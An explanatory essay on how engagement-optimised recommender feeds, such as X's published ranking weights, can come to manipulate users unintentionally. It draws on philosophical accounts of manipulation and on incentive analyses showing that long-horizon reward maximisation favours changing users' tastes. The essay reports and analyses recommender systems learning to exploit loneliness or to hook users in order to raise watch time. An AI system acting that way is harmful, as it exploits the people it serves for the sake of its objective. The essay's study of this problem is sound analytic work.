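# How recommendation platforms can manipulate users without anyone intending it

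## How recommendation systems work and what they are trained to maximise

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees, usually by predicting how the user will respond to them. Recommender systems fill the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, choose the next video on YouTube, and suggest films on Netflix and products on Amazon. Amazon ran the first widely known one in the late 1990s, and social media companies mostly followed in the 2010s. Narayanan (2023) argues in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that large platforms now need recommender systems because there is far more material relevant to each user than they have time to read.

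Most social media platforms rank items by expected engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, shares, viewing time and return visits. A system built to raise engagement may come to manipulate people. Manipulation here means influence that exploits or bypasses a person's judgement, usually without the person noticing. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation also requires intent, and this working definition leaves that question open.

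*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is about manipulation that a system may learn without its designers intending it. It sets aside cases where people use these systems to manipulate others on purpose, such as disinformation campaigns. The same distinction excludes persuasive advertising and faking clicks on adverts, because in each case someone intends the result. An engineer who sets a system to raise viewing time may intend only that, even if the system does it by wearing down people's resolve to go to bed.

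### From the candidate pool to the feed

X (formerly Twitter) gives the clearest view of how a platform builds a feed. In 2026 it published a description of its For You feed, and on 13 August it added the weights that the feed actually uses, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site. X withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

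When a user opens the app, the system fetches her recent likes, replies and shares, and the list of accounts she follows. According to X's documentation (X, 2026), it then gathers candidate posts from two pools. One holds recent posts from accounts she follows, and the other holds posts from everyone else. To search the second pool, a neural network represents the user as a list of numbers and each post as a list of the same length. The system multiplies her list by a post's list entry by entry, adds up the products, and retrieves the posts with the highest totals. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen, and posts from accounts she has blocked.

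A few thousand candidates remain from a stock that Twitter's *RETREIVAL SIGNALS* put at about a billion for an earlier version of the system. Platforms make this crude first cut because an accurate prediction for every pairing of user and post would take far too long. They run their slower, more accurate model only on the short list. For Facebook's short-video feed, Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* describes a much shorter list, with a lightweight model picking roughly 10 to 100 videos for the later stages.

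The more compute-intensive model estimates how likely the user is to respond to each candidate post in various ways, such as liking, replying, reposting, copying the link, following the author, muting, blocking or reporting. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which is based on an AI-assisted reading of the August code, counts about sixty such predictions. The recommender in effect looks up how similar users responded to similar posts. Its individual predictions have modest success, and Narayanan notes that users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them. The predictions are more accurate in aggregate.

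The system must then turn sixty probabilities into one order, and it does this with a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

This example compares two posts using invented probabilities and X's published weights for four of the responses. Post A is a friend's holiday photograph, and Post B is a stranger's provocative remark about politics.

| Response | Weight | Probability, A | Contribution, A | Probability, B | Contribution, B |
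|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.03 | 0.150 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| Report | −234 | 0.00005 | −0.012 | 0.0003 | −0.070 |
| Score | | | 0.083 | | 0.140 |

Post B ranks higher because of the predicted chance of a reply, even though the user is less than half as likely to like it and six times as likely to report it. If the chance of a report were twice as large, B would score 0.070 and rank below A. The weights multiply this user's predicted probabilities, not the number of likes or reports a post already has, so some readers of the code were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). Reports are also very rare, so their weight has to be large to matter at all.

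The system then adjusts the summed scores in several ways. For example, a second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score, and a post from an account the user does not follow keeps 75%. The second adjustment would lower B's score in the example to 0.105, which is still higher than A's. The system picks the 50 posts with the highest scores, removes those that fail a final visibility check, and displays 35.

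People at X chose the weights, but the model learned the probabilities from past behaviour, and the company says in its documentation that it has removed every hand-written rule about which features of a post matter. Narayanan likewise observes that platforms in general employ hundreds of psychologists, yet their ranking uses very little human insight into what hooks people. So if quarrelsome posts do well, there is probably no line of code that favours quarrels. The model learns from users' records that these posts draw replies, and a weight on replies is enough to raise them in the ranking, even if whoever set it had friendly conversation in mind.

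### Why engagement stands in for value

Companies want revenue and returning customers, and many of their engineers presumably want those customers to be glad they came. These aims don't help a platform choose which post to show a particular person now, because nobody can trace a year of satisfaction back to one post. But the platform can measure engagement immediately for every item. Meta says that likes and other interactions provide billions of training examples, but concedes that they are only an indirect measure of what people enjoy. Some users, for example, like a post and then ask to see fewer posts of that kind.

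The proxy has some basis. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Several of these platforms had kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, and those users spent substantially less time on the platform and came back less often than users with ranked feeds. The ranked feeds used much besides engagement predictions, so the result does not isolate the effect of those predictions. Still, it is fair evidence that ranked feeds give people something they return for.

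Returning is also behaviour, however, and behaviour is ambiguous evidence of what a person wants. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference, and one learned by asking a stated preference. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a formal result that an observer cannot infer both an agent's preferences and how rational the agent is from behaviour alone, without assumptions about what counts as rational. A user who watches an angry video to the end may have wanted to watch it, or may have wanted to stop and failed, and the record is the same in both cases. She may also have a meta-preference, a preference about her own preferences or habits, such as wishing she cared less for angry videos, and viewing time does not measure that either.

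Franklin and colleagues add that industry has largely given up on user ratings because they predict behaviour less well than past behaviour does. This is a poor reason to drop ratings if they were meant to capture something that behaviour leaves out. Companies have partly accepted this. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks people in the feed how well a video matches their interests. Only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's older rules of thumb had marked as matches were matches according to users.

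This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The engagement an item draws can be written as M = V + E, where V is its value to the user and E is everything else that makes people click or stay, such as a misleading headline or a cliffhanger. Across a typical set of items, M may be a decent guide to V. But a recommender picks the few items with the highest M out of thousands, and those tend to have a high E as well. If V and E are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, then on average half of a chosen item's lead in M over the typical item comes from E. Stricter selection increases that lead, including the part that is worth nothing to the user.

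If items rich in E tend to be poor in V, things are worse, since choosing by M can then lower V outright. Many of the participants whom Cunningham and colleagues consulted had found something of this sort on their own platforms: predicted engagement often ran against measures of quality, above all for political and health content. (Quality in their sense, such as a low spam or toxicity score, belongs to the item and does not depend on who is looking, so it is only a rough cousin of V.)

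Narayanan illustrates the law with advertisements for toenail fungus remedies. So few people click on any advert that a revolting picture can get more clicks than other adverts if one viewer in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity. The system counts those clicks as a success and does not record everyone else's disgust. YouTube had a milder form of the problem, clickbait, before it switched from optimising for clicks to optimising for viewing time in 2012.

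### One response ahead, or many

How a system maximises its objective matters as much as what the objective is. As X describes it, the company's ranking model is trained by supervised learning, in which engineers give a model past cases with their outcomes (this user saw this post and replied) and adjust it until its predicted probabilities fit those outcomes. This training rewards the model for predicting replies accurately, not for making them more likely. The system promotes engagement when it sorts candidate posts by score and displays the top ones. Such a system is myopic, meaning that it maximises the response to the next item without accounting for how that item affects the user afterwards.

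Reinforcement learning, by contrast, trains a system on the consequences of its own choices. The system displays an item, receives a reward such as minutes watched, observes the user's new state and chooses again. Training favours the way of choosing that yields the largest total reward over many steps. Suppose one video would hold a user for ten minutes today and leave her habits unchanged, so that she watches for ten minutes tomorrow too. Another would hold her for only six minutes today, but it opens a long series, and tomorrow she would watch for twenty. A myopic system, which counts only today's minutes, displays the ten-minute video. A long-horizon system, which counts both days, starts her on the series because the total is 26 minutes rather than 20.

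Those figures don't show whether she is better off. The series may be excellent, or she may carry on because she has already put hours into it. Carroll and colleagues use the second case, an example of the sunk-cost fallacy, to illustrate how a system could benefit from a weakness in human judgement. They say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour would increase its reward in training. In a model where the user's later states affect later rewards, a system that maximises the sum of rewards has an incentive to influence those states. It may not act on that incentive, because with too little data or training it may never find the strategy that would increase its reward.

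### Where the pressure acts

Optimisation pressure is the repeated selection, by training or testing, of whatever raises the objective. The discussion so far has covered this pressure inside the model and its ranking step. It also acts through the company's routine testing and through the people who make the content, and neither requires a model that looks ahead.

Companies change their recommenders constantly and use A/B tests to decide which changes to keep. Engineers randomly assign users to two groups, give one the current version and the other the new one, and compare the results. Because the assignment is random, any difference too large to be explained by chance must come from the change. Meta tested its survey-based model this way on more than 10 million users and reported 5.2% more engagement and 5.4% more high survey ratings. Cunningham and colleagues describe the measures that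 platforms use. A test before launch typically runs for one or two weeks and measures things like clicks and views. Companies may also evaluate a team's work over six to twelve months by comparison with a group of users who never received the new features. Above these team-level measures are company-wide goals, such as the number of daily users.

This cycle of retraining, tuning and testing is the outer loop, and it selects for effects that no one has looked for. For example, one of two versions of a feed might leave people slightly restless, so that they open the app more often. If that version scores better in a two-week test, the team launches it. This can happen even if the ranking model is strictly myopic and the engineers don't know why that version did better.

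Longer tests catch some mistakes. In one, Facebook found that extra notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. But a company makes many changes in a year and can test only a few of them for that long. These tests also assume that a change shown to one group of users doesn't affect the other group. Narayanan points out that if a new version makes public debate coarser, it does so for both groups, so the test shows no difference between them.

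Creators learn from results too. Narayanan estimates that a post 10% more engaging than another by the same author may reach a hundred times as many people once the system has compounded the difference. This is a strong lesson for people who depend on an audience, and they can apply it without understanding the system, by copying whatever did well last week. Such lessons spread faster when the system's workings are public. Fifteen days after X released its weights, Houghton (2026), in *X Opens Algorithm*, explained to musicians and marketers what they meant for video, replies and links.

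A ranking formula can reward deliberate provocation that its designers did not intend to encourage. A former social media producer at Fox News recalled that the channel posted divisive material on purpose because it drew comments, which counted heavily in Facebook's ranking. Facebook had introduced that formula to show users more posts from their friends and family.

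## Whether manipulation requires an intention to manipulate

The Fox News staff who posted divisive material to draw comments did so deliberately. Philosophers who write about manipulation have mostly had deliberate manipulators in mind. A favourite example is Shakespeare's Iago, who plants a handkerchief to make Othello believe that his wife is unfaithful. It is less clear whether a harmful pattern that a ranking system learned without anyone intending it should count as manipulation.

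An invented case helps to test the answers. Nora has moved to a city where she knows nobody, and she watches short videos late into the night. Her feed ranks videos by predicted viewing time. The ranking model has learned from other users' records that people with her habits watch sad videos longest, so a few appear in her feed, and she watches them to the end. The model is then trained on those views too. Week by week the videos get sadder, Nora sleeps less, and she turns down the few invitations she gets. She thinks she is just passing the time. Nobody at the company wanted this or knows about it.

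### Covert and intentional exploitation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines a manipulator as someone who intentionally and covertly influences another person's decisions by targeting and exploiting weak points in how that person decides. Influence is covert in this sense if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was influencing her. This separates manipulation from persuasion, which openly offers her reasons to weigh, and from coercion, which openly leaves her only one sensible option. The weak points may be common to nearly everyone, such as the tendency to follow a crowd, or personal, such as a particular fear or an empty bank account.

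One of Susser and colleagues' examples resembles Nora's situation. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt stressed, useless or like a failure. Facebook said it had never used this information to target adverts at teenagers. An advertiser who did use it, for example to sell diet pills to teenagers at their lowest, would meet every part of the definition. Nora's feed meets most of it, since the influence is covert and exploits her loneliness. But nobody intends this, so by their definition nobody has manipulated her.

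Whether the company targets Nora's loneliness is debatable. The company does intend to influence how long people watch. But the word "targeting" suggests a manipulator who knows roughly which weakness he is aiming at, and nobody at the company knows that Nora is lonely.

Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, report an argument from the philosopher Marcia Baron that manipulation requires intention. If somebody apologises for having manipulated you, but adds that they didn't mean to and didn't realise they were doing it, the apology sounds strange. According to Baron, this is because it treats manipulation as something a person can do unintentionally. The way people assign blame also suggests that manipulation requires intention, since they take manipulation as grounds for blame and usually blame only those who can form intentions.

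Jongepier and Klenk distinguish two easily confused requirements. The general requirement is that a manipulator must be capable of having intentions at all, while the specific one is that a manipulator must have an intention with a certain content. Robert Noggle, for example, holds that manipulators intend their victims to violate some norm that governs belief, desire or emotion. Nora's feed fails the general requirement unless machines can have intentions. The company's engineers meet it because they are people, but they fail Noggle's requirement because they had no intentions about Nora's emotions.

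After a divorce, it would be ordinary for someone to say, "I'm sorry I manipulated you, I only saw afterwards what I'd been doing." The supposed strangeness of apologizing for unintended manipulation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that manipulation requires intention.

### Recklessness and hidden motives

According to Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson, in Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), Baron thinks that a manipulator must intend to get the other person to do something and must have too little concern for that person as an agent. The manipulator need not think of this as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues describe her view as saying that the manipulator has an aim and is reckless about how to achieve it. A salesman who will say whatever closes the sale fits this well, even if he thinks of himself as a good communicator.

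On Baron's view, whether Nora was manipulated depends on what the staff intended and knew. They do intend people to watch more. They look reckless if they launched the next version after seeing figures suggesting that isolated users were watching more and more sad videos, but not if they had looked for such harm and found none. Baron's account fits imperfectly in either case, because it describes one person trying to influence another, whereas the engineers wanted to raise average viewing across millions of people. What they ought to have known is a separate question, about negligence.

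Kate Manne goes further than Baron. As Pepp and colleagues recount her example, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. She has no conscious wish to make them feel guilty, but they do feel guilty, and Manne judges that Joan is manipulating them. Manne also discusses Neal, a character in a David Foster Wallace story who tries very hard to stop manipulating people but can't. Manne still thinks manipulation requires a motive, though it may be unconscious. If Joan had no such motive, she wouldn't have manipulated her relatives, even if they felt manipulated.

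A ranking model presumably has no unconscious, so Manne's view doesn't make Nora's feed a manipulator. But it undermines the argument from the apology, because Joan could sincerely say that she never meant to make anyone feel guilty. Her behaviour may be manipulative because of her buried motive, or because the guilt her presents produce is part of why she keeps giving them. If the second explanation is right, something without a mind could meet the same condition.

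### Influence that serves a function

Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues that manipulation doesn't require an intention to manipulate. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) defines it as influence that is aimed at a goal and whose means are not explained by the purpose of revealing reasons to the person. He calls this the indifference view. The influence can't be an accident, but having a function is enough to make it "aimed". For instance, a website that makes a subscription hard to cancel has the function of locking customers in, and that function explains its design whatever any one designer intended.

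The indifference concerns how the influence works. Someone who persuades well tries to show you why you have reason to do or believe something, while a manipulator uses whatever is effective. Klenk borrows a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician gives her voters good arguments only because she has worked out that this will win her the election. If lies worked better, she would lie. Klenk counts her as a manipulator even though her arguments are good. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense. A liar wants you to believe something false, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether it's false. Klenk used to call the manipulator's attitude carelessness, but gave up the word because many manipulators plan carefully.

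On this view, Nora's feed is a clear case of manipulation. The function of the sad videos is to keep her watching, and whether she has any good reason to watch them does not affect their ranking. Klenk analyzes YouTube's "watch next" recommendations in much the same way.

The view may count too much as manipulation, though. Suppose the same feed offers Nora's neighbour, a keen cook, an excellent video on sharpening knives, which he enjoys and puts to use. The system chose it with the same objective and the same indifference to his reasons. If his feed is manipulative too, calling Nora's feed manipulative no longer identifies what went wrong for her. Klenk concedes, when discussing generative AI, that the view needs to avoid being too broad. He suggests comparing the means chosen with those that someone trying to reveal reasons would have chosen. By that test, the knife video is probably not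 manipulative, since a well-meaning friend might also have recommended it. But Gorin's politician would not be manipulative either, since a sincere candidate could have given the same speeches. It is hard to see how the view can count the politician as manipulative without also counting the cook's feed.

In a footnote to *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk also doubts that covert influence nobody intends could be manipulation. He writes that this "does not seem right" but leaves his reasons for another occasion.

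His chapter on injustice instead separates the manipulator's behaviour from the victim's. According to Klenk, a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, no matter who or what caused it. Whatever is wrong with how Othello came to his belief would still be wrong if a robot took Iago's place. So Nora could be a victim of manipulation even if there is no manipulator. But one would have to show that the feed does her an injustice, and people who disagree about manipulation are likely to disagree also about what platforms owe their users.

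### Three ways to make sense of manipulative machines

Pepp and colleagues ask whether machines can manipulate people, and try to answer without first settling whether machines can have intentions. They explore three mutually incompatible approaches.

The conservative approach is to argue that the ordinary concept of manipulation never required intention. Some philosophers already define manipulation by its effect on the victim. Anne Barnhill defines it roughly as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion, in ways typically not in that person's interest. Allen Wood holds that manipulation gets around or subverts a person's rational decision-making, and he accepts that an institution such as advertising can do this without any individual manipulator. Nora's feed would count as manipulative under either definition.

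If causing someone to fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion were enough for manipulation, some accidents would count too. Pepp and colleagues imagine Jane, who is superstitious about stepping on cracks in the pavement. She mistakes a streak of mud for a crack, feels afraid and changes her step. They also imagine Daniel, who has left a destructive relationship built on heavy drinking. In a shop he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, and he feels an overwhelming longing to drink. Jane and Daniel both fall short of the ideals, but it would be absurd to say that the mud or the stranger had manipulated them.

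They therefore add a necessary condition. A feature or behaviour that influences people is manipulative only if it is there partly because it tends to have that influence. The mud fails this condition because Jane's fear of cracks is not why it looks like one. Joan's presents meet it, since she gives them partly because they tend to make neglectful relatives feel guilty. Nora's sad videos also meet it, since they are in her feed partly because they tend to hold the attention of people like her.

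Another approach is to treat talk of machines manipulating people as loose talk. Strictly speaking, machines can't manipulate anyone, but it may be useful to speak as if they could, much as people say that a washing machine is playing pranks. On this approach, "the feed is manipulating Nora" means something like "the feed is doing to Nora what a manipulator would do". Such talk might help people predict what a system will do and bring it within the scope of criticism and regulation. Pepp and colleagues admit that it could turn out to be unhelpful, and it obviously risks sending people looking for a schemer who doesn't exist.

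The remaining approach, which they tentatively prefer, follows the philosopher Sally Haslanger in choosing whichever version of a concept best serves its purpose. If people want a concept of manipulation partly to prevent harmful influence, it should pick out sources that produce such influence repeatedly. Nobody can eliminate misleading mud, but a recommender may exploit the loneliness of a great many users, and its owner can change it. If the concept doesn't require intention, regulators also don't have to judge what anyone intended.

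These are good reasons to want a word for what Nora's feed does, but weaker reasons to call it "manipulation". That word gets much of its force from deliberate manipulators like Iago, so applying it to a ranking formula may condemn the formula unfairly. Baron makes a related complaint about Wood's example, saying that we should speak of advertisers who manipulate rather than of advertising that does. This works for advertisers, who usually know what they're doing, but there is no comparable person in Nora's case.

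### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues, who are mostly computer scientists, want a measurable notion of manipulation. They describe four axes along which definitions differ. One is incentives, in the sense used in the previous section. Nora's feed has an incentive to show her sadder videos if they keep her watching longer. But a system doesn't manipulate anyone just by having an incentive it never acts on, and an untrained system with random settings could conceivably do something manipulative by chance, without any incentive.

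Carroll and colleagues use the axis of intent to separate flukes from reliable patterns. They say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how a behaviour affects an objective. They stress that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind or moral status. One of them, Henry Ashton, has proposed a more exact test modelled on criminal law. Under his test, a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

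This test can be applied to two versions of Nora's feed. The myopic version ranks videos by how long it predicts she will watch them. It has other videos to choose from, it records her viewing time, it predicts that she will watch, and its objective is longer viewing. So it arguably intends, in Ashton's thin sense, for her to watch the next video. But it doesn't intend to make her sadder, because it makes no prediction about her mood. A long-horizon version might have learned that sad videos tonight lead to more viewing next month because they leave her lonelier. It could then intend her loneliness as well, provided that some part of it tracks how lonely she is.

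It is hard to find out whether a system intends to manipulate, because its model of the world is often implicit in its parameters, where engineers can't simply look it up. Carroll and colleagues conclude that a definition that includes intent is hard to apply, because there is no agreed way to measure intent and no agreed threshold for how much is enough. Yet a definition that leaves intent out is too broad. Recommenders sometimes try out items more or less at random to learn how people respond. Suppose one such trial shows Nora a very sad video that harms her. She has no idea why she saw it, and the system's objective would reward showing it. A definition based only on incentive, covertness and harm would count this as manipulation, even though it was an accident.

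Carroll and colleagues stress that none of this excuses the designers. They use "intent" to describe how a system's behaviour relates to its objective, and the people who chose the objective and launched the system remain responsible for making it safe. If anything, a finding of intent makes the designers more to blame, because they could have discovered a reliable pattern by testing.

Covertness seems the most natural requirement, and Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a prerequisite. They call an influence persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if she knows about it but doesn't accept it. But it is unclear what she has to be unaware of for the influence to be covert. Nora knows that software picks her videos, but doesn't know that it has been picking sadder ones. Asking her whether she had noticed may not show whether she had, because people tend to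 say yes to such questions.

Manipulation can also happen openly. Klenk cites Barnhill's example of a father who tells his daughter that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. She feels guilty and cancels the trip, even though she may see exactly what he is doing. In another of Gorin's cases, a man openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again so that he will get the promotion they both want. Susser and colleagues would reply that people can take an influence into account when they decide if they know about it. But knowing about the temptation does little to help an alcoholic resist it, and knowing how her feed works wouldn't necessarily help Nora either. If she read an article explaining it and carried on watching until three in the morning, it would be strange to say that the manipulation had stopped. It would be even stranger to call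 it coercion, since she can close the app whenever she likes.

Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. To apply this definition, we have to choose an alternative to compare with. Nora could have had a chronological feed, a competitor's app or no app at all, and she might have been lonely with any of them. Comparing her with her earlier self doesn't solve the problem, because people change anyway, often for the better. Harm also seems unnecessary for manipulation. Susser and colleagues think that a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulating its customers, and that this may be justified. It is better to treat harm as a reason to worry about some cases of manipulation more than others.

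### Whether every influence counts without intent

Critics may object that if manipulation doesn't require intent, all influence will count as manipulation. Some proposals come close to this. Carroll and colleagues mention work that classifies all intentional influence by an AI system as manipulative, whether or not it does harm. They reply that a system that chooses maths exercises for students is supposed to change what the students believe. A student can also ask for that influence. Another of Klenk's essays, *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (Cardiff University, 2024), gives the simpler case of a passenger who warns the driver about an obstacle in the road, which is influence the driver should welcome.

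The objection fails if one combines two conditions from the accounts above. Wood's condition is that the influence works by exploiting or bypassing the person's judgement. Pepp and colleagues' condition is that its tendency to work in that way is part of why it occurs. The maths system meets neither condition if it teaches by giving students reasons. The mud on the pavement meets only the first, since it misleads Jane but isn't there because it misleads her. The same is true of the sad video that Nora saw in a random trial. The knife video is in the neighbour's feed because it holds his attention, but it does so by being useful to him, not by exploiting or bypassing his judgement.

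This also answers the worry about accidents that led Carroll and colleagues to consider intent. A video shown in a random trial doesn't count as manipulation because nothing had selected it for its effect. But a system can select for an effect without planning, either through training or through the outer loop, as with the feed that wins its A/B test by making people restless. In that case the model may have no intent in Carroll's sense and the staff may have none in the ordinary sense, but the feature is still there because of its effect on people.

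Whether Nora's feed meets both conditions depends on why she keeps watching. It does if the videos keep her up against her better judgement by playing on her loneliness, but not if she finds some company in them and would say so on reflection. Their emotional content doesn't show which is the case, because emotions can be reasonable responses, as in Jongepier and Klenk's example of anger at an injustice. Her viewing record doesn't show it either, because she watches for the same number of minutes in both cases.

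### Feeds that work against second-order desires

Brown (2026) starts from that ambiguity in *Recommended Selves* and argues that the literatures on manipulation and digital addiction both point to a deeper problem. He uses Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, which are what people spontaneously want, and second-order desires, which are what they want to want. (Second-order desires are among the meta-preferences of the previous section.) Nora wants to watch another video, but she also wants to be someone who goes to bed. Brown calls acting on desires one endorses "volitional alignment", and he argues that feeds work against it by design because they rely on behaviour.

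A viewing record doesn't show whether the person wanted to keep watching, as with the angry video in the previous section. Brown adds that some viewing behaviour barely counts as a decision. A user may stay on a video for twelve seconds because it is eye-catching or because his spouse has started talking to him. Either way, the recommender will probably offer him similar videos.

This diagnosis has the advantage of requiring neither intent nor covertness. Nora might know everything about her feed, and it could still be making her less like the person she wants to be. But the argument proves less than Brown claims. If behaviour were merely uninformative about second-order desires, a feed that relied on it would sometimes hinder those desires and sometimes, by luck, help people become who they want to be. To show that feeds work *against* those desires, Brown also has to show that the things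 that hold people's attention tend to be things they wish didn't. That is plausible for clickbait but doubtful for cooking videos, and we would need evidence about actual users to know how common it is.

A platform can frustrate a user's second-order desires, which are desires about what to want, without manipulating the user. If someone stops scrolling because their spouse is talking, the system may record the pause as interest and fill the feed with unwanted videos, but this is only a mistake. Jongepier and Klenk note that manipulation can also bring people's urges into line with their higher-order desires. A friend who tricks a smoker into giving up has manipulated him into doing what he wanted to want to do.

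Brown also thinks that recommendations can help people understand themselves. He cites Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. Nora might likewise look at a month of sad videos and see for the first time how lonely she has been. But because she can't see why the videos were recommended, she could also draw the wrong conclusion, for instance if they were recommended only because they were popular in her neighbourhood.

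### What turns on the label

Barnhill doubts that it is very productive to ask whether some online influence really is manipulation. As Jongepier and Klenk summarise her chapter in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, she would rather ask what worries people when they use the word, and whether that worry is justified. Those questions cover everything that matters about Nora's case, which is that she is losing sleep and company and a system is selecting videos that make this worse.

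Cardiff University's essay argues that the label "manipulation" is still useful because it helps people see at once what an instance of influence has in common with others that look very different, so they don't have to judge every new design from scratch. But how much people learn from the label depends on whether manipulation is wrong by definition. Jongepier and Klenk report Wood's observation that people often explain what is wrong with social media by saying it is manipulative. If "manipulative" already meant "wrong", that would explain very little. Wood's example of manipulation that deserves applause is a politician who skilfully silences a heckler instead of having security remove him.

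Jongepier and Klenk also take seriously the possibility that manipulation has no set of necessary and sufficient conditions, and that its cases only resemble one another, like members of a family. If so, Nora's feed resembles Iago because it exploits a weakness that its victim doesn't see, though unlike him it has no plot. Two people could agree about everything else and still disagree about whether to call the feed manipulative or only harmful, because one of them thinks a plot is essential. The case for the broader use of "manipulative" seems stronger, as long as applying it to a feed doesn't imply that anyone at the company is a manipulator.

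The choice affects how someone investigates a platform. If manipulation requires intention, an investigator needs to look for evidence in memos and messages, and she has to drop the charge if she finds no one who meant to exploit lonely people. If selection for the effect is enough, she also needs to know the feed's objective, what its training rewarded and why the chosen versions won their tests.

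## Theoretical arguments that an engagement objective rewards changing the user

Someone who knows what a feed is rewarded for in training can often work out, without looking at any user's records, whether changing the users would increase that reward. If so, the system has an incentive to change them, even if nobody at the company has thought of it.

### Paths that run through the user

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) answers such questions with causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, decision nodes stand for what the system chooses, utility nodes for the quantity its training rewards, and structure nodes for anything else that matters, such as the user's opinions. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. An arrow from a node to a decision means the system knows that node's value when it chooses.

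In one of their examples, a recommender picks a series of posts for a user, and its utility is the number of clicks. Posts affect clicks along two paths:

posts → clicks

posts → user's opinions → clicks

The designers want the system to work along the direct path, by finding posts that suit the opinions the user already has. They don't want it to show her polarising posts that change her opinions and, through them, what she will click on later.

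Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an instrumental control incentive on something if influencing that thing is a means to more utility. Their exact definition compares two quantities. Let U be the clicks the system gets, and let X be the user's opinions. Let U(X_d) be the clicks it would get if it showed the same posts as before, but her opinions developed as though it had made some other decision d. The system has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal way of choosing posts and given what it knows when it chooses,

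E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

where E means the expected value. In other words, the effect of the posts on her opinions matters to the expected number of clicks, over and above everything else the posts do. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility.

Side effects therefore don't create an instrumental control incentive. A feed that strains people's eyes has no incentive to do so unless tired eyes change how they click. The system might also do better if a user had held different opinions before she joined, but it has no instrumental control incentive on those earlier opinions, because its posts can't change them.

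The theorem shows only where an incentive is possible. Whether there is one, and how strong it is, depends on numbers that the diagram leaves out. The same path also covers changes that are good for the user. For example, a video on sharpening knives may turn someone into a keener cook, who then clicks on more cooking videos.

The way engineers train a system can also change its diagram, as Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) note in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. A myopic system's utility includes only the response to the next item, so its diagram has no path from today's item through the user's tastes tomorrow to that utility. The diagram still has a short path, because a thumbnail can arouse the curiosity that makes the user click on it.

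### A user with two states

A simple example illustrates when changing a user's tastes can increase engagement. Suppose Ruth has broad tastes and opens an app once a day. If the app shows her item A, a short documentary, she watches for 10 minutes and her tastes stay the same. If it shows her item B, an episode in a feud between two video bloggers, she watches for only 6 minutes but becomes hooked. After that, she watches B for 14 minutes each time it is shown, and still watches A for only 10.

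| Days counted | Minutes if the app always shows A | Minutes if it always shows B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 34 |
| 30 | 300 | 412 |

A system that counts only one day's minutes shows her A. If it counts two days, A and B tie, and if it counts three or more, the best plan is to show her B from the start. Mixed schedules don't help. For example, showing A once and then B twice gives 10 + 6 + 14 = 30 minutes, less than the 34 from showing B three times.

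This example fits the definition of an instrumental control incentive. Over three days, the optimal plan yields 34 minutes of watch time. If the app still showed B every day, but Ruth's tastes developed as though she had been watching A, she would never get hooked and would watch for 6 minutes a day, or 18 in total. The 16-minute difference comes entirely from the change in her tastes.

Engineers often discount future rewards instead of stopping after a fixed number of days. Suppose a minute tomorrow counts for a fraction γ of a minute today, a minute the day after for γ², and so on without end. Always showing A is then worth 10/(1 − γ), and always showing B is worth 6 + 14γ/(1 − γ). B is worth more whenever γ is greater than one half, so the incentive exists even with fairly heavy discounting.

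Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give an example with the same structure in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. He values the first such item at −100, but once converted he values each further item at +100. If the system adds up the value he gives each item when he sees it, converting him gives a higher total over any horizon longer than two steps. They argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly do this, because a click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

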